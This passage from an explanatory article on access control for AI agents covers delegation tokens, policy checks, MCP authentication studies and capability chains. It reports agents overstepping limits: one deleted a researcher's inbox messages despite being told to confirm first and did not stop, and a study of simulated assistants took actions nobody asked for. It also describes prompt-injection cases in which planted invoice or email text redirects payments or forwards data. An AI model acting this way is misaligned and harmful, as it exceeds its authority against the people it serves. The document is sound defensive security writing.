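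The "grant" entry is not part of the standard, so the company would have to define it. It refers the payment system to a record of the supplier, the €20,000 total and the Friday deadline. The expiry time is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and means 10:05 UTC on Wednesday 9 December 2026. The token could last for a few minutes even though the grant lasts until Friday, and the agent would request a new token when needed. Olivier recommends also naming the person who approved the authority, so that an investigator can find out who allowed an unusual action.

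Naming both the clerk and the agent helps only if the payment system checks both names. If it checks only the clerk's name ("sub"), the agent gets all the clerk's powers, as with a borrowed login. If it checks only the agent's name ("act"), Hardy's confused deputy problem returns, because every clerk who uses the agent gets the same powers through it, including clerks who aren't allowed to make payments themselves.

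The standard request format has only one subject field. Olivier describes a draft extension from February 2026 that puts the user in that field and requires the agent's identity in the context field when the agent works autonomously. A policy can then judge the user and the agent separately. Olivier's employer sells authorisation software and contributes to the group that drafted the extension, but the case for identifying both does not depend on its product.

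### Working out what the agent may do

Once the payment system knows the user, the agent and the grant, it can work out the agent's effective permissions. A request should go ahead only if the clerk may make that payment, the agent's role allows it and the grant covers it. Treating each of these as a set of permitted requests gives

effective permissions = (user's permissions) ∩ (role's permissions) ∩ (grant)

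where ∩ means the requests that belong to both sets. Leaving out any of the three would create a way around a limit. If the system ignored the user's permissions, a junior clerk with a €5,000 limit could pay €10,000 by asking the agent to do it. If it ignored the role, a carelessly written grant could let the agent use the clerk's full €25,000 limit. Without the grant, the agent could pay any supplier at any time.

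For the running example, the largest payment the agent may make next is

min(€25,000, €10,000, €20,000 − amount already paid under the grant)

Before the first payment, the per-payment limit is min(25,000, 10,000, 20,000), or €10,000, which is the limit set by the role. If the supplier sends an approved invoice for €12,000, the clerk can pay it personally but the agent can't.

The agent's payment limit can change as it spends. After the first two payments in request C, the grant has €1,000 left, so the limit for the next payment falls from €10,000 to €1,000.

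The agent's limit can change for other reasons too. If the company cuts the clerk's limit to €6,000 on Tuesday, the agent's limit should fall to €6,000 at once, without anyone editing the agent's role or the grant. This works only if the payment system looks up the clerk's current limit rather than relying on a figure copied into the token on Monday.

Within a session, an agent has the permissions of all its roles, but it can use only those that the user also has and the grant allows. If an administrator gives the agent a second role, the new role adds its permissions to the first role's, and they can combine in the way Bucci warns about. Keeping the grant narrow helps protect against roles that accumulate over the years.

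Some agents work overnight with no particular employee behind them, so there are no user permissions to include in the calculation. One response is to forbid such work. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes that agents act only when a user has delegated authority to them. A company that wants unattended agents could instead name a department as the principal and write down the department's limits. Using the permissions of the agent's owner would be easier, but owners tend to be senior and have more authority than the task needs.

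A request must fall inside all three sets to be authorised, but that may not be enough. Request B falls inside all three, yet the rule on recently changed accounts holds it back.

### Why a role does not settle what an agent will do

Roles suit stable jobs, but an agent chooses its own steps. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that role-based systems assume software working under a role will behave as expected for that role, whereas an agent "writes what the role means". In their example, an agent drafting a report from approved records could work locally or send the records to an outside analysis service. An administrator who watched it use the outside service and then granted exactly the permissions that method required would have granted too much, because the agent could have drafted the report locally without disclosing the records.

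Similarly, an accounts agent may need to read supplier records and send email to ask about a wrong invoice number. With the same two permissions, it could email the entire supplier file to a stranger, and nothing in its role distinguishes the two actions.

Employees choose their own steps too, and a clerk with the same permissions could also send out the supplier file. Companies accept this partly because they trust their employees' judgement, as Windley argues, and partly because they can train clerks, who know they could lose their jobs. Roles have never determined behaviour, so the objection is mainly that agents may lack the other safeguards companies have relied on.

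Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 definition of a role offers a partial remedy. Their roles gave people access to particular programs, and each program limited what they could do with the data. A company could likewise give its agent a "pay approved invoice" function that takes only an invoice number and looks up the amount and bank account itself. The agent could still pay the wrong invoice, but small print in an invoice could not make it enter a new account number. However, someone has to build such a function for each kind of task, and the agent becomes less useful for tasks they did not foresee.

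Creating a new role for every exception also causes problems. Olivier describes a support worker whose supervisor lets them make one unusually large adjustment to one customer's bill. If an administrator handles this by giving the worker a more senior role, the extra power covers every customer's bill and lasts until someone removes it. The log shows only that the worker had the role at the time, not who approved it or why. A grant avoids these problems because it can specify the customer, the approver and the expiry date.

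Several proposals therefore keep existing permissions as an outer limit and add delegation and task scope on top. Ibrahim and Li work this out in detail for systems that decide access from relationships, such as who owns a folder or which project a document belongs to. Their method can also represent ordinary roles, as groups of users. It leaves the rules for people alone and adds a way in for agents:

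who has access = (people who already had it) ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents with a delegation from those people)

where ∪ means everything in either set. "In scope" means that the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the document belongs to. In their example, Bob may view a folder of engineering documents and delegates to an agent for one hour. Someone also starts a session for the agent in the engineering department. The agent can now view the folder. When the hour ends, or if someone removes the session from engineering, it loses access, and Bob's own permissions stay as they were.

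Ibrahim and Li prove that adding their rules does not change what people can do, and that agents get access only through the intersection. They measured the added computing time on large artificial sets of permissions. This is some evidence that the method is practical, but not of how well real companies would set the scopes. Unlike the calculation for the accounts agent, theirs has no separate limit for the agent's role. It mainly restricts which documents or records an agent can reach, because they consider actions harder to list in advance. For payments, a company would still need a rule about amounts.

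Their basic rules also appear to leave a gap. They check whether some user with access has delegated to the agent, but not whether the agent is making the current request for that user. An agent that works for both Bob and a colleague without access might therefore open Bob's folder while helping the colleague. Checking the user named in a token like the one above would close the gap.

Wei and Xiong want to go further and define authority by its effects, such as which records the agent reads, who receives the data and how much money it spends. This fits the email example much better than a permission to "send email". They prove several results about their model, but one depends on each tool having an accurate description of its effects, and they have not measured the model in use. For now it is probably more practical to use the role to rule out whole systems the agent never needs, and to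 make the grant as detailed as possible.

### Where the standards stand

No agreed standard yet covers all of this for AI agents. In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is planning a project to show how existing identity standards could apply. Booth and colleagues wrote the project's concept paper, and NIST took comments on it from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The paper considers OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing identities across many systems at once. It covers agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources.

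The paper poses many of the difficult points as questions, such as how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to connect an agent's identity to that of a human who approves what it does. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk for a November conference, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The identity company SpruceID (2026) answered that every agent needs a unique identifier in the environment where it runs, and should receive its identity and its capabilities together. Companies that sell identity products have an interest in such answers, though NIST has come to the same view on unique identifiers.

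NIST's August post argues that organisations should start with the standards they already have. It recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that work for only one service, and points to newer OAuth extensions that can describe a request in more detail than "create payments". The post also warns that an agent with strict limits may still find a forgotten credential and use it to get more access, so the company also needs to clean up its other accounts. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. On 27 October, it published a second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

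The project is still at an early stage. By mid-November NCCoE had posted a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was still inviting more, but it had not yet published a draft project description. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) A company that connects an agent to its payment system this year will have to make most of these choices itself.

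### Tool servers that do not ask who is calling

Many services that agents use are further behind than the standards. Agents often reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Programs called MCP servers offer the tools, and if a server is remote, an agent anywhere on the internet may be able to call its tools. The first version of the protocol did not require remote servers to authenticate callers, but a March 2025 revision made OAuth the required framework for authentication over the web.

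In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what servers do in practice. They found 28,715 possible addresses using two search engines that index devices and services on the internet. They sent each address the protocol's opening message and kept those that replied correctly, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found one mistake.

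| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40% figure is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers in Zhou and colleagues' random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, put online without authentication. Anyone who found it could look up more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. The study counts only servers that search engines can find, so it gives no estimate for servers inside company networks.

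Using OAuth did not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Of these servers, 96.6% had a flaw in dynamic client registration, a feature that lets a program sign itself up with a server without an administrator. The 119 may be less secure than average, because the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls.

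A later study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The 380 include servers that used fixed tokens or API keys instead. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. Some of the fixed tokens in the later study were empty or easy to guess, which is hardly better than having none. The study also found 687 tools, across a wider group of 640 servers, for running commands on the server's computer without a credential.

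If the accounts-payable agent's payment tool were on an open server, the €10,000 limit would protect very little. Even if the company's own software correctly checked the clerk, the role and the grant before each of the agent's calls, anyone else who found the server could call the tool directly. A server that accepts one fixed key from every agent is only somewhat better, because the key does not identify the agent or the clerk it is working for.

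## Writing the policy and checking it at the moment of action

A server that checks who is calling still needs rules for judging each request. A role can let the accounts-payable agent create payments of up to €10,000, but it is poorly suited to the company's rule on changed accounts, which depends on when the supplier's bank details last changed.

Attribute-based access control deals with such cases. An attribute is any fact that the system can look up about the principal, the agent, the action, the resource or the circumstances, and a rule tests one or more of them. For the accounts agent, rules might cover:

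- amount: refuse any payment above €10,000
- recipient: pay only the account on file for the supplier
- data type: let the agent email an invoice, but not a file of suppliers' bank details
- time: refuse payments after the grant's deadline
- purpose: pay only against an approved invoice

A company could try to get the same result with roles, but with 50 suppliers and four payment limits it would need 200 roles.

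Purpose is the hardest attribute to test. An agent can write any purpose in a request, and planted text can influence what it writes. The payment system should therefore take the purpose from a record that the agent cannot edit, such as the grant or the approved invoice.

### Deciding and enforcing

Engineers usually split the work between two components. The policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer, and the enforcement point acts on it. For a supplier payment, the steps are:

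1. The agent sends its request to the payment system, which is the enforcement point.
2. The payment system checks the token and passes the clerk, agent, action, account and amount to the decision point.
3. The decision point looks up the supplier's record, the state of the grant and the amount already paid, then evaluates the rules.
4. The payment system pays, refuses or holds the payment for approval, and logs the answer with the version of the policy.

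With this split, a company can change a rule once for every system that uses the decision point, but each of those systems depends on getting an answer from it. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents against manipulative conversations, includes a guard that let 22 calls through in one run when its checking step failed on them.

Both components belong outside the agent, because a rule in the agent's instructions is only more input text, which the language model may not follow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to.

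Where the check sits outside the agent also matters. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy system that can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools. The proxy needs no changes to the agent's code, but it cannot check tools built into the agent. The safest place to check payments is the payment system, because every caller has to go through it, including one that has bypassed the agent.

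The check should happen just before the payment goes out, because an agent may plan a payment in the morning and send it in the afternoon, after the supplier's details have changed. Wei and Xiong propose checking the whole plan first, to see whether the task fits the grant, and then checking each call again as it runs. The later check protects the money, and it must cover the exact account that will receive the payment, since the supplier's name could be linked to a different account an hour later.

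### The changed-account rule in pseudocode

The rule can end in ALLOW, REFUSE or ASK, which holds the payment until an eligible person decides.

```
default: REFUSE

within_limits =
    the action is "pay invoice"
    and the invoice is approved and comes from the grant's supplier
    and the account is the supplier's current account on file
    and the grant is active and its deadline has not passed
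    and amount <= min(clerk's limit, role's limit,
                      grant's total - amount already paid)

second_approval =
    someone other than the clerk has approved
    this invoice, this amount and this account

ALLOW if within_limits and the account changed more than 30 days ago
ALLOW if within_limits and the account changed in the last 30 days
         and second_approval
ASK   if within_limits and the account changed in the last 30 days
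         and not second_approval
```

If the date of the last change is missing, none of the final three rules applies and the default refuses the payment. A rule written as "allow unless the account changed in the last 30 days" would have allowed it. Entering an account for the first time should also count as a change, or the rule would not cover a new supplier.

An approval does not lift the other limits. If a request exceeds the grant, the system refuses it without troubling an approver.

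| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. €8,000, usual account | Allow | Within every limit |
| B. €8,000, account changed yesterday | Ask | No second approval yet |
| C. Three payments of €9,500 | Allow, allow, refuse | Only €1,000 of the grant remains for the third |
| D. €8,000 at 03:00 from an unknown machine | Allow | No rule tests the hour or the machine |

The result for C depends on the system checking the remaining total and reserving the money in a single step, especially if several agents share the limit. For D, the company could add a rule against payments at night, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand, and it would also block payments from agents the company runs overnight on purpose.

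### How "send this summary to Alice" becomes "may send mail"

A correct rule can lose its conditions on the way to the system that acts on it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice:

1. The user approves sending summary S to Alice.
2. The policy system correctly records the action, the content and the recipient.
3. The token server has only a general permission for email, so it issues a token that means "may send mail".
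4. The mail service confirms that the token is genuine and covers sending mail. It would accept a message to Bob with a different file attached.

Each component did its own job correctly. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the whole chain should meet, which in simplified form is

effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy permits

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. In the example, the right-hand side contains only "S goes to Alice", while the left-hand side contains any message to anyone. Losing a restriction never makes a policy stricter, so errors of this kind always favour an attacker.

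One remedy is to carry the recipient and content in the token and have the mail service check them. Another is to check them at a gateway that every message must pass through. Wei and Xiong also suggest attaching a digest of the governing rules to each message, so that the next system can detect a missing one. They note that MCP does not yet have a field for this.

Rules about tools have a related weakness, because a ban on the email tool doesn't prevent an agent from putting the summary in a shared folder or a calendar invitation. A rule about effects, of the kind Wei and Xiong favour, avoids this because "disclose S to Alice and nobody else" would apply to every tool that can disclose anything. The enforcement point then needs a description of what each call can do with the arguments supplied, which Zhou and Zhang call an effect contract. Under Wei and Xiong's model, the enforcement point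 refuses any call without a contract. A new version of a tool also needs a new contract, because it might start forwarding data to an outside company while keeping the same name and inputs.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives a small example of a rule that covers only part of an effect. The rule checked where a request was going but ignored its contents. On 22 constructed actions, it blocked all six prohibited ones and none of the 14 legitimate ones. It missed the other two, which the test included as known blind spots. One sent a sensitive line of text to a permitted address.

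### Rules that administrators write

Most companies start with rules that their own staff write. Staff can review and test these rules before they take effect, and text that an agent reads later cannot change them. But it is hard to foresee what agents will need.

*Permission Denied* (2026) measured how a strict policy derived from NIST's security controls affected coding agents. Of 89 tasks, 50 could still use their original reference solution, 32 needed a different one, and seven became impossible. Agents ran into the policy in 14.4% of trials on the first group (counting only tasks the study could evaluate), 51.6% on the second and 67.8% on the third. The policy therefore interfered mostly with a minority of tasks, which a company could find by testing before it switched the policy on.

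How a guard applies the rules also affects how well it works. *TACT-Bench* compared two guards. One judged each call against the written policy and the full conversation, and it blocked between 18.4% and 38.3% of legitimate calls that would change something, depending on the agent's model. The other worked at the level of individual tools, and it eliminated policy breaches in ordinary conversations without preventing legitimate work.

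### Rules that a model derives from the task

A language model can write a narrow policy for each task, which no administrator has time to do. But planted text may influence that model as easily as it influences the agent.

Conseca, a Google prototype described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), avoids this by restricting what the policy writer can read. The policy writer receives the user's request and context that the developer trusts, such as the user's address list, but not the contents of emails. It writes a rule for each tool with a short explanation, and ordinary code enforces the rules.

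In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy forbids deleting email and permits sending it if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The explanation adds that the recipient must be on Alice's list of work contacts, but the rule doesn't require that. It would accept an address ending in "@work.com.example.net", which belongs to a different domain. It would also block a reply with the subject "Server down", because the subject doesn't contain "urgent". Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that explanations match the rules, and this example suggests that the experts need to check carefully.

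On 20 office tasks, each run five times, the agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy and none with a fixed policy that blocked every change. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, it could do so only when the user had asked it to carry out tasks in urgent emails. Conseca depends on the model understanding what the user wants without reading the emails, so it has trouble with requests such as "do what my manager's email asks".

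Progent lets the policy change as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes a broader policy. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which might lead the model to propose adding the email tool too.

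Progent handles both proposals the same way. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. For the accounts agent, cutting the cap from €10,000 to €8,000 would pass automatically. Cutting the cap while adding a second supplier would need approval, because the agent could then make a €5,000 payment to that supplier, which P would not allow.

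Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another set, ASB. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to represent a careless user. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, and when a person reviewed these and the initial policy, no attack succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could cause Progent's updates to relax the policy. The solver now detects any such change, but someone still has to reject it.

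Progent assumes that the user's own request is honest, and it can't stop an attack that uses only the calls the task needs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that on a new and larger set of tasks Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of legitimate runs. One cause was that a fixed list of recipients can't take account of why a message is being sent. In some runs the user wanted to email someone called Lily, while in others an attacker had planted the instruction to email her, but the list had to either allow her address in both cases or block it in both.

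That comparison used one Progent policy per agent rather than one per task. A policy written for the task could have included Lily only when the user asked to email her. The 69.2% is therefore better evidence against fixed lists than against Progent as Shi and colleagues designed it.

AgentDojo may also overstate how well defences work. Li and Wen (2026), in *AgentDyn*, criticise existing benchmarks for lacking helpful instructions from third parties, like those in Alice's to-do list. A defence that ignored every instruction in an email would score well on such a benchmark but fail to carry out the tasks on Alice's list.

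### Rules that a model extracts from documents

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) turns the plain-English rules in companies' existing handbooks and regulations into a form that software can check. It uses a model to extract individual rules, rewrite vague ones in terms of observable facts, and group them by the actions they govern. When an agent proposes an action, the system establishes the relevant facts and evaluates the rules against them.

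The rules carry weights, which the system learns from examples, because some extracted rules may be wrong. It compares the probability of a safe state with and without the action, and allows the action if

P(with action) − P(without action) ≥ ε

where ε is a tolerance that the operator sets. Suppose an action breaks one rule of weight θ and affects no others. The difference is then −tanh(θ/2), or about −0.76 for a weight of 2 and −0.10 for a weight of 0.2. If ε is −0.2, the system blocks the first action and allows the second. This reduces false alarms, but it means that an agent can break a written rule and still get permission. For a rule like the one on changed accounts, most companies would want no such tolerance.

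Chen and colleagues report that ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of rule violations on their own benchmark and raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe cases. The system can enforce a rule only if the model extracted it faithfully and the system can observe the facts the rule refers to. With "Pay only suppliers in good standing", for example, the model might extract the rule incorrectly, and the system might be unable to observe whether a supplier is in good standing.

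Extraction is hard to get right. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked a model to turn 372 written access rules into code for Open Policy Agent, a widely used decision point. With a single prompt, only 15.3% of the results compiled, met style rules, allowed what they should and refused what they should. Breaking the job into steps and testing the output raised this to 50.3%. Some results failed only on style, so these figures understate how often the code expressed the rule correctly.

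The errors in meaning tended to make the policy too permissive. A condition such as "for their team" disappeared, or a rule about "the assigned nurse" became a rule about all nurses. The single-prompt version also got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong, often by writing no active prohibition. If the system refuses by default, testing one rule alone can miss this mistake, because the action is refused anyway. The mistake shows up when another rule allows the same action and nothing overrides it.

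*ActGov* (2026) adds a safeguard for policies that a model drafts and revises. People fix certain security rules in advance, and a solver searches for any action that the draft would allow but those rules forbid. The draft goes into use only if no such action exists. This check would catch a draft that dropped the changed-account rule, if people had included that rule among the fixed ones.

### An experiment with rules that users wrote

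Yan tested whether users, who know their own preferences, are well placed to write the rules themselves. The study ran on 4 and 5 August 2026 with US adults who did not work in software. Of the 121 people who finished, 113 remained after exclusions Yan had set in advance. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them, and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

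There were three conditions:

- **Case-by-case approval.** The participant allowed or denied every action.
- **Automated review.** A model had sorted the actions beforehand. Eight ran automatically, and the participant decided the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Written policy.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

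| | Case by case | Automated review | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Yan preregistered overreach blocking as one of the outcomes, specifying it publicly before collecting data. After adjustment for the action and the order of events, the written policy blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was not statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. Participants allowed most of the necessary actions in all three conditions. Two preregistered predictions in favour of written rules also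 failed. The rules did not reliably save time compared with case-by-case approval, and they did not match people's earlier preferences better than automated review.

Yan assigned the first 100 participants to conditions at random, but then recruited more for the written policy alone. Among the 94 people left from the initial sample, the written policy did slightly worse than in the full sample, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than case-by-case approval (9.8 to 40.2). The later recruits therefore do not explain the result, although only 16 people in the initial sample had written a policy.

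Participants mostly put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they usually approved the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under written policies, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. "Never" rules stopped 31 more overreach actions, but also 11 necessary ones. For private information, "never" would have blocked both cases of overreach without interfering with the assigned tasks. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there, which was reasonable because they did not know in advance what would come up that day.

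The experiment put no real money or data at risk and covered only one simulated day. Its four categories were broad, so people may have chosen "ask" because the alternatives were too crude. The three conditions differed in several ways at once, so Yan cannot attribute the result to users having written the rules. Some overreach may also have been welcome. When participants' rules led the assistant to ask whether it should phone the airport to confirm the flight, all 31 of those participants approved the call.

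A real product would also have to assign each tool to a category. Yan did this by hand for the experiment and separately tested how well a model could do it. In a simulation, the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

### Who should write the rules

Yan's result is a reason not to rely on broad rules from individual users. It is weaker evidence about companies, because a finance department can look through last year's payments before choosing a rule, and can make the rule much narrower than "spend money: ask". None of these studies compares administrators, users and models on the same tasks, so any division of the work among them is partly a guess.

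For the accounts agent, the company should write the rules that protect it from its staff as well as outsiders. The clerk should not be able to loosen the changed-account rule, since it exists partly to check the clerk. A model could draft the grant for each task from the clerk's request, within the company's limits, and the clerk could tighten it. Someone with the authority to expand the grant should approve any expansion, and code should enforce the final grant. The published results for Conseca, Progent and ShieldAgent rely largely on models from 2024, and current models would probably draft better policies. Their drafts would still need testing, because a missing condition is easy to overlook.

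Progent applies an organisation's fixed rules before the policy for the task. If a fixed rule explicitly allows a call, the call goes ahead even if the task's policy would forbid it. A general rule allowing supplier payments up to €10,000 would therefore override a grant limited to one supplier. The company should use fixed rules only for prohibitions, or require every layer of policy to allow a payment before it goes out.

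Before switching on a new policy, the company can run it against several months of past requests and count how many it would allow, refuse and send for approval. Payments it would wrongly refuse show where a rule is too strict. If it would send most requests for approval, the people reviewing them would still be making most of the decisions.

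## Passing authority along a chain and taking it back

So far the accounts-payable agent has made every payment itself. It might instead ask an invoice agent to match the supplier's invoices with deliveries and pay the correct ones. The invoice agent might then use a transfer tool to send the money. Each of them needs some authority, and the company must be able to take all of it back.

Bucci warns that a company that forbids its agents to delegate will end up with shared credentials, because an agent that can't pass on a small part of its authority can only hand over all of it.

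### Each step can only narrow

An agent may pass on at most what it holds. Security engineers call the narrowing attenuation. In Wei and Xiong's definition, a new grant can permit only acts that the old one permits. It must keep the old one's restrictions and obligations, such as getting an approval, and it can be valid only while the old one is. In part:

permitted acts (new) ⊆ permitted acts (old)

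obligations (new) ⊇ obligations (old)

where ⊇ means that the left side contains everything on the right. If every step follows the rule, the last agent in the chain can do nothing that the first grant did not permit, however long the chain is.

It can be hard to tell which of two grants is narrower. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) sets out rules for comparing them field by field. A delegated credential can lower an amount, remove recipients or shorten the period of validity, but it can't raise the amount, add recipients, extend the period or drop a required condition. The proposal has no official standing. One person submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards.

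It is less obvious whether one rate limit is narrower than another. Suppose the accounts agent may make 10 payments an hour and gives the invoice agent a limit of 100 a day. The new limit is lower on average, but the invoice agent could make all 100 payments in the first hour. Kroehl therefore requires both limits to cover the same length of time, unless someone has defined a sound way to compare them. A service that can't determine whether a condition is narrower must refuse the credential.

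### A three-step chain

A credential can carry these conditions. The best-known early design is the macaroon, a token to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats. According to *Vouchsafe* (2026), each new caveat narrows what the token permits, and a nested HMAC protects the list of caveats. An HMAC combines a secret key with a text to produce a short tag. Nobody can compute the tag without the key or work out the key from the tag.

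Suppose the payment system has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for the agent's grant, G-2291. The agents then pass it down the chain:

| Who receives it | Condition added | Tag received |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent | c1: only to account 4471, up to €10,000 per payment, until Friday | t1 = HMAC(t0, c1) |
| Invoice agent | c2: only invoice 318, up to €8,000, until noon on Wednesday | t2 = HMAC(t1, c2) |
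| Transfer tool | c3: exactly €8,000, within five minutes | t3 = HMAC(t2, c3) |

The starting value is t0 = HMAC(K, "G-2291"), which only the payment system can compute. Each agent uses its own tag as the key to compute the next tag, then passes on the list of conditions and the new tag, but not its own.

To pay, the transfer tool presents the grant's number, all three conditions and t3. The payment system starts from K, recomputes the tags in order and compares the last one with t3. It then checks that the payment meets every condition. If the tool deleted c3 to get more time, it would need t2 to match the shorter list, but it has only t3.

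The invoice agent could add a condition such as "up to €50,000", and the tags would still match, but c1 would still limit the payment to €10,000. Some later designs reject the attempt outright. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system of capability tokens for agents, treats a request to widen authority as malformed.

Anyone who checks a macaroon this way needs the secret key K, which is awkward when the service belongs to another company. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check the chain without a secret. *AIP* (2026) uses Biscuit to record who delegated to whom. The person or system that starts the chain signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of steps. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming itself and the recipient, and the last agent can add a block recording the result and its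 cost.

The extra checking takes little time. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report on cA2A, which adds narrowing credentials to A2A, an open protocol for passing tasks between agents. In that report, verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

### The case for capabilities

Credentials like these are capabilities. A capability specifies a permitted act and is sent with the request. Because the capability itself grants permission, the payment system doesn't need to look up the holder in a list of who may do what.

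Defenders of capabilities say that this lookup creates the confused deputy problem. In Hardy's compiler story, the user chose the file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions. Under a capability design, the user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which they did not have, so the compiler would not have needed to detect a trick.

The same argument applies to the false invoice with new bank details in small print. If the payment system looks up the agent's name and checks only that the agent may create payments, the fraudster can choose where the money goes. In the chain above, the payment system wrote account 4471 into the credential before any agent read the invoice. Naming another account in the invoice doesn't give the agent a credential for paying it.

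Wei and Xiong prove a general version of this. Text that an agent reads can influence which permitted acts it attempts, but cannot expand what is permitted. The proof assumes that grants arrive signed and that an enforcement point checks the details of every call. The agent can still make bad choices within a loose grant. If the grant lists both Alice and Bob as possible recipients, planted text can get the agent to choose Bob.

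Capabilities also suit an agent that works for several people. The agent can present the credential from whichever clerk set the task, so the payment system does not have to work out whose authority applies. But an agent with credentials from two clerks could present the wrong one, perhaps because it followed an instruction in something it read. Running a separate copy of the agent for each clerk would prevent this.

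An identity-based system can protect against the confused deputy as well as capabilities do if its token names both the clerk and the agent and the payment system checks every detail of the request against the grant. The confused deputy is therefore a weaker argument against careful lookups than against the broad ones most organisations use. In practice, capabilities have the advantage of sending the narrow limits to the service with the request, whereas a lookup can miss a limit if somebody forgets to include it.

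### What the credential leaves out

A macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it. Narrowing the token limits the damage. A thief with t3 could only pay the real supplier €8,000 within five minutes, although t1 would be more useful to a thief. In Kroehl's design, the service sends the agent a fresh random value that the agent must sign with its private key, so a copied credential is useless without the key.

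A precise credential can also go out of date. If the supplier really does change banks on Tuesday, the macaroon still directs the money to account 4471 on Wednesday. The payment system could also check the supplier's current record, but then the credential alone would no longer determine where the money goes.

A delegation's purpose is even harder to check. *AIP* requires every delegation to describe its purpose, which would help an investigator, but a payment system can't easily test whether a payment serves a purpose written in ordinary English. Bucci notes that UCAN and ZCAP, two other capability formats, enforce narrowing at every step but do not track whether the task has ended.

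A credential also cannot keep a running total of spending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that the spending ceiling in *AIP* applies to each token, so the surrounding system has to track what the agents spend together. If the accounts agent gives each of two helpers a credential with a €20,000 ceiling, both credentials obey the narrowing rule, but together they allow €40,000 of spending.

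### Request C and the shared total

In request C, each €9,500 payment passes when checked alone. The third would bring the total to €28,500, which exceeds the grant of €20,000, but the payment system can refuse it only if it has a record of the first two.

Even a running total can fail when two agents use the same grant. Suppose one payment has gone out, leaving €10,500, and agents A and B each ask to pay €9,500 at nearly the same moment:

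| | Check first, record later | Reserve first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks | Passes, since €10,500 is left | Passes, and the system reserves €9,500 |
| Agent B asks | Passes, since the record still shows €10,500 | Fails, since only €1,000 is left |
| Total after payment | €28,500 | €19,000 |

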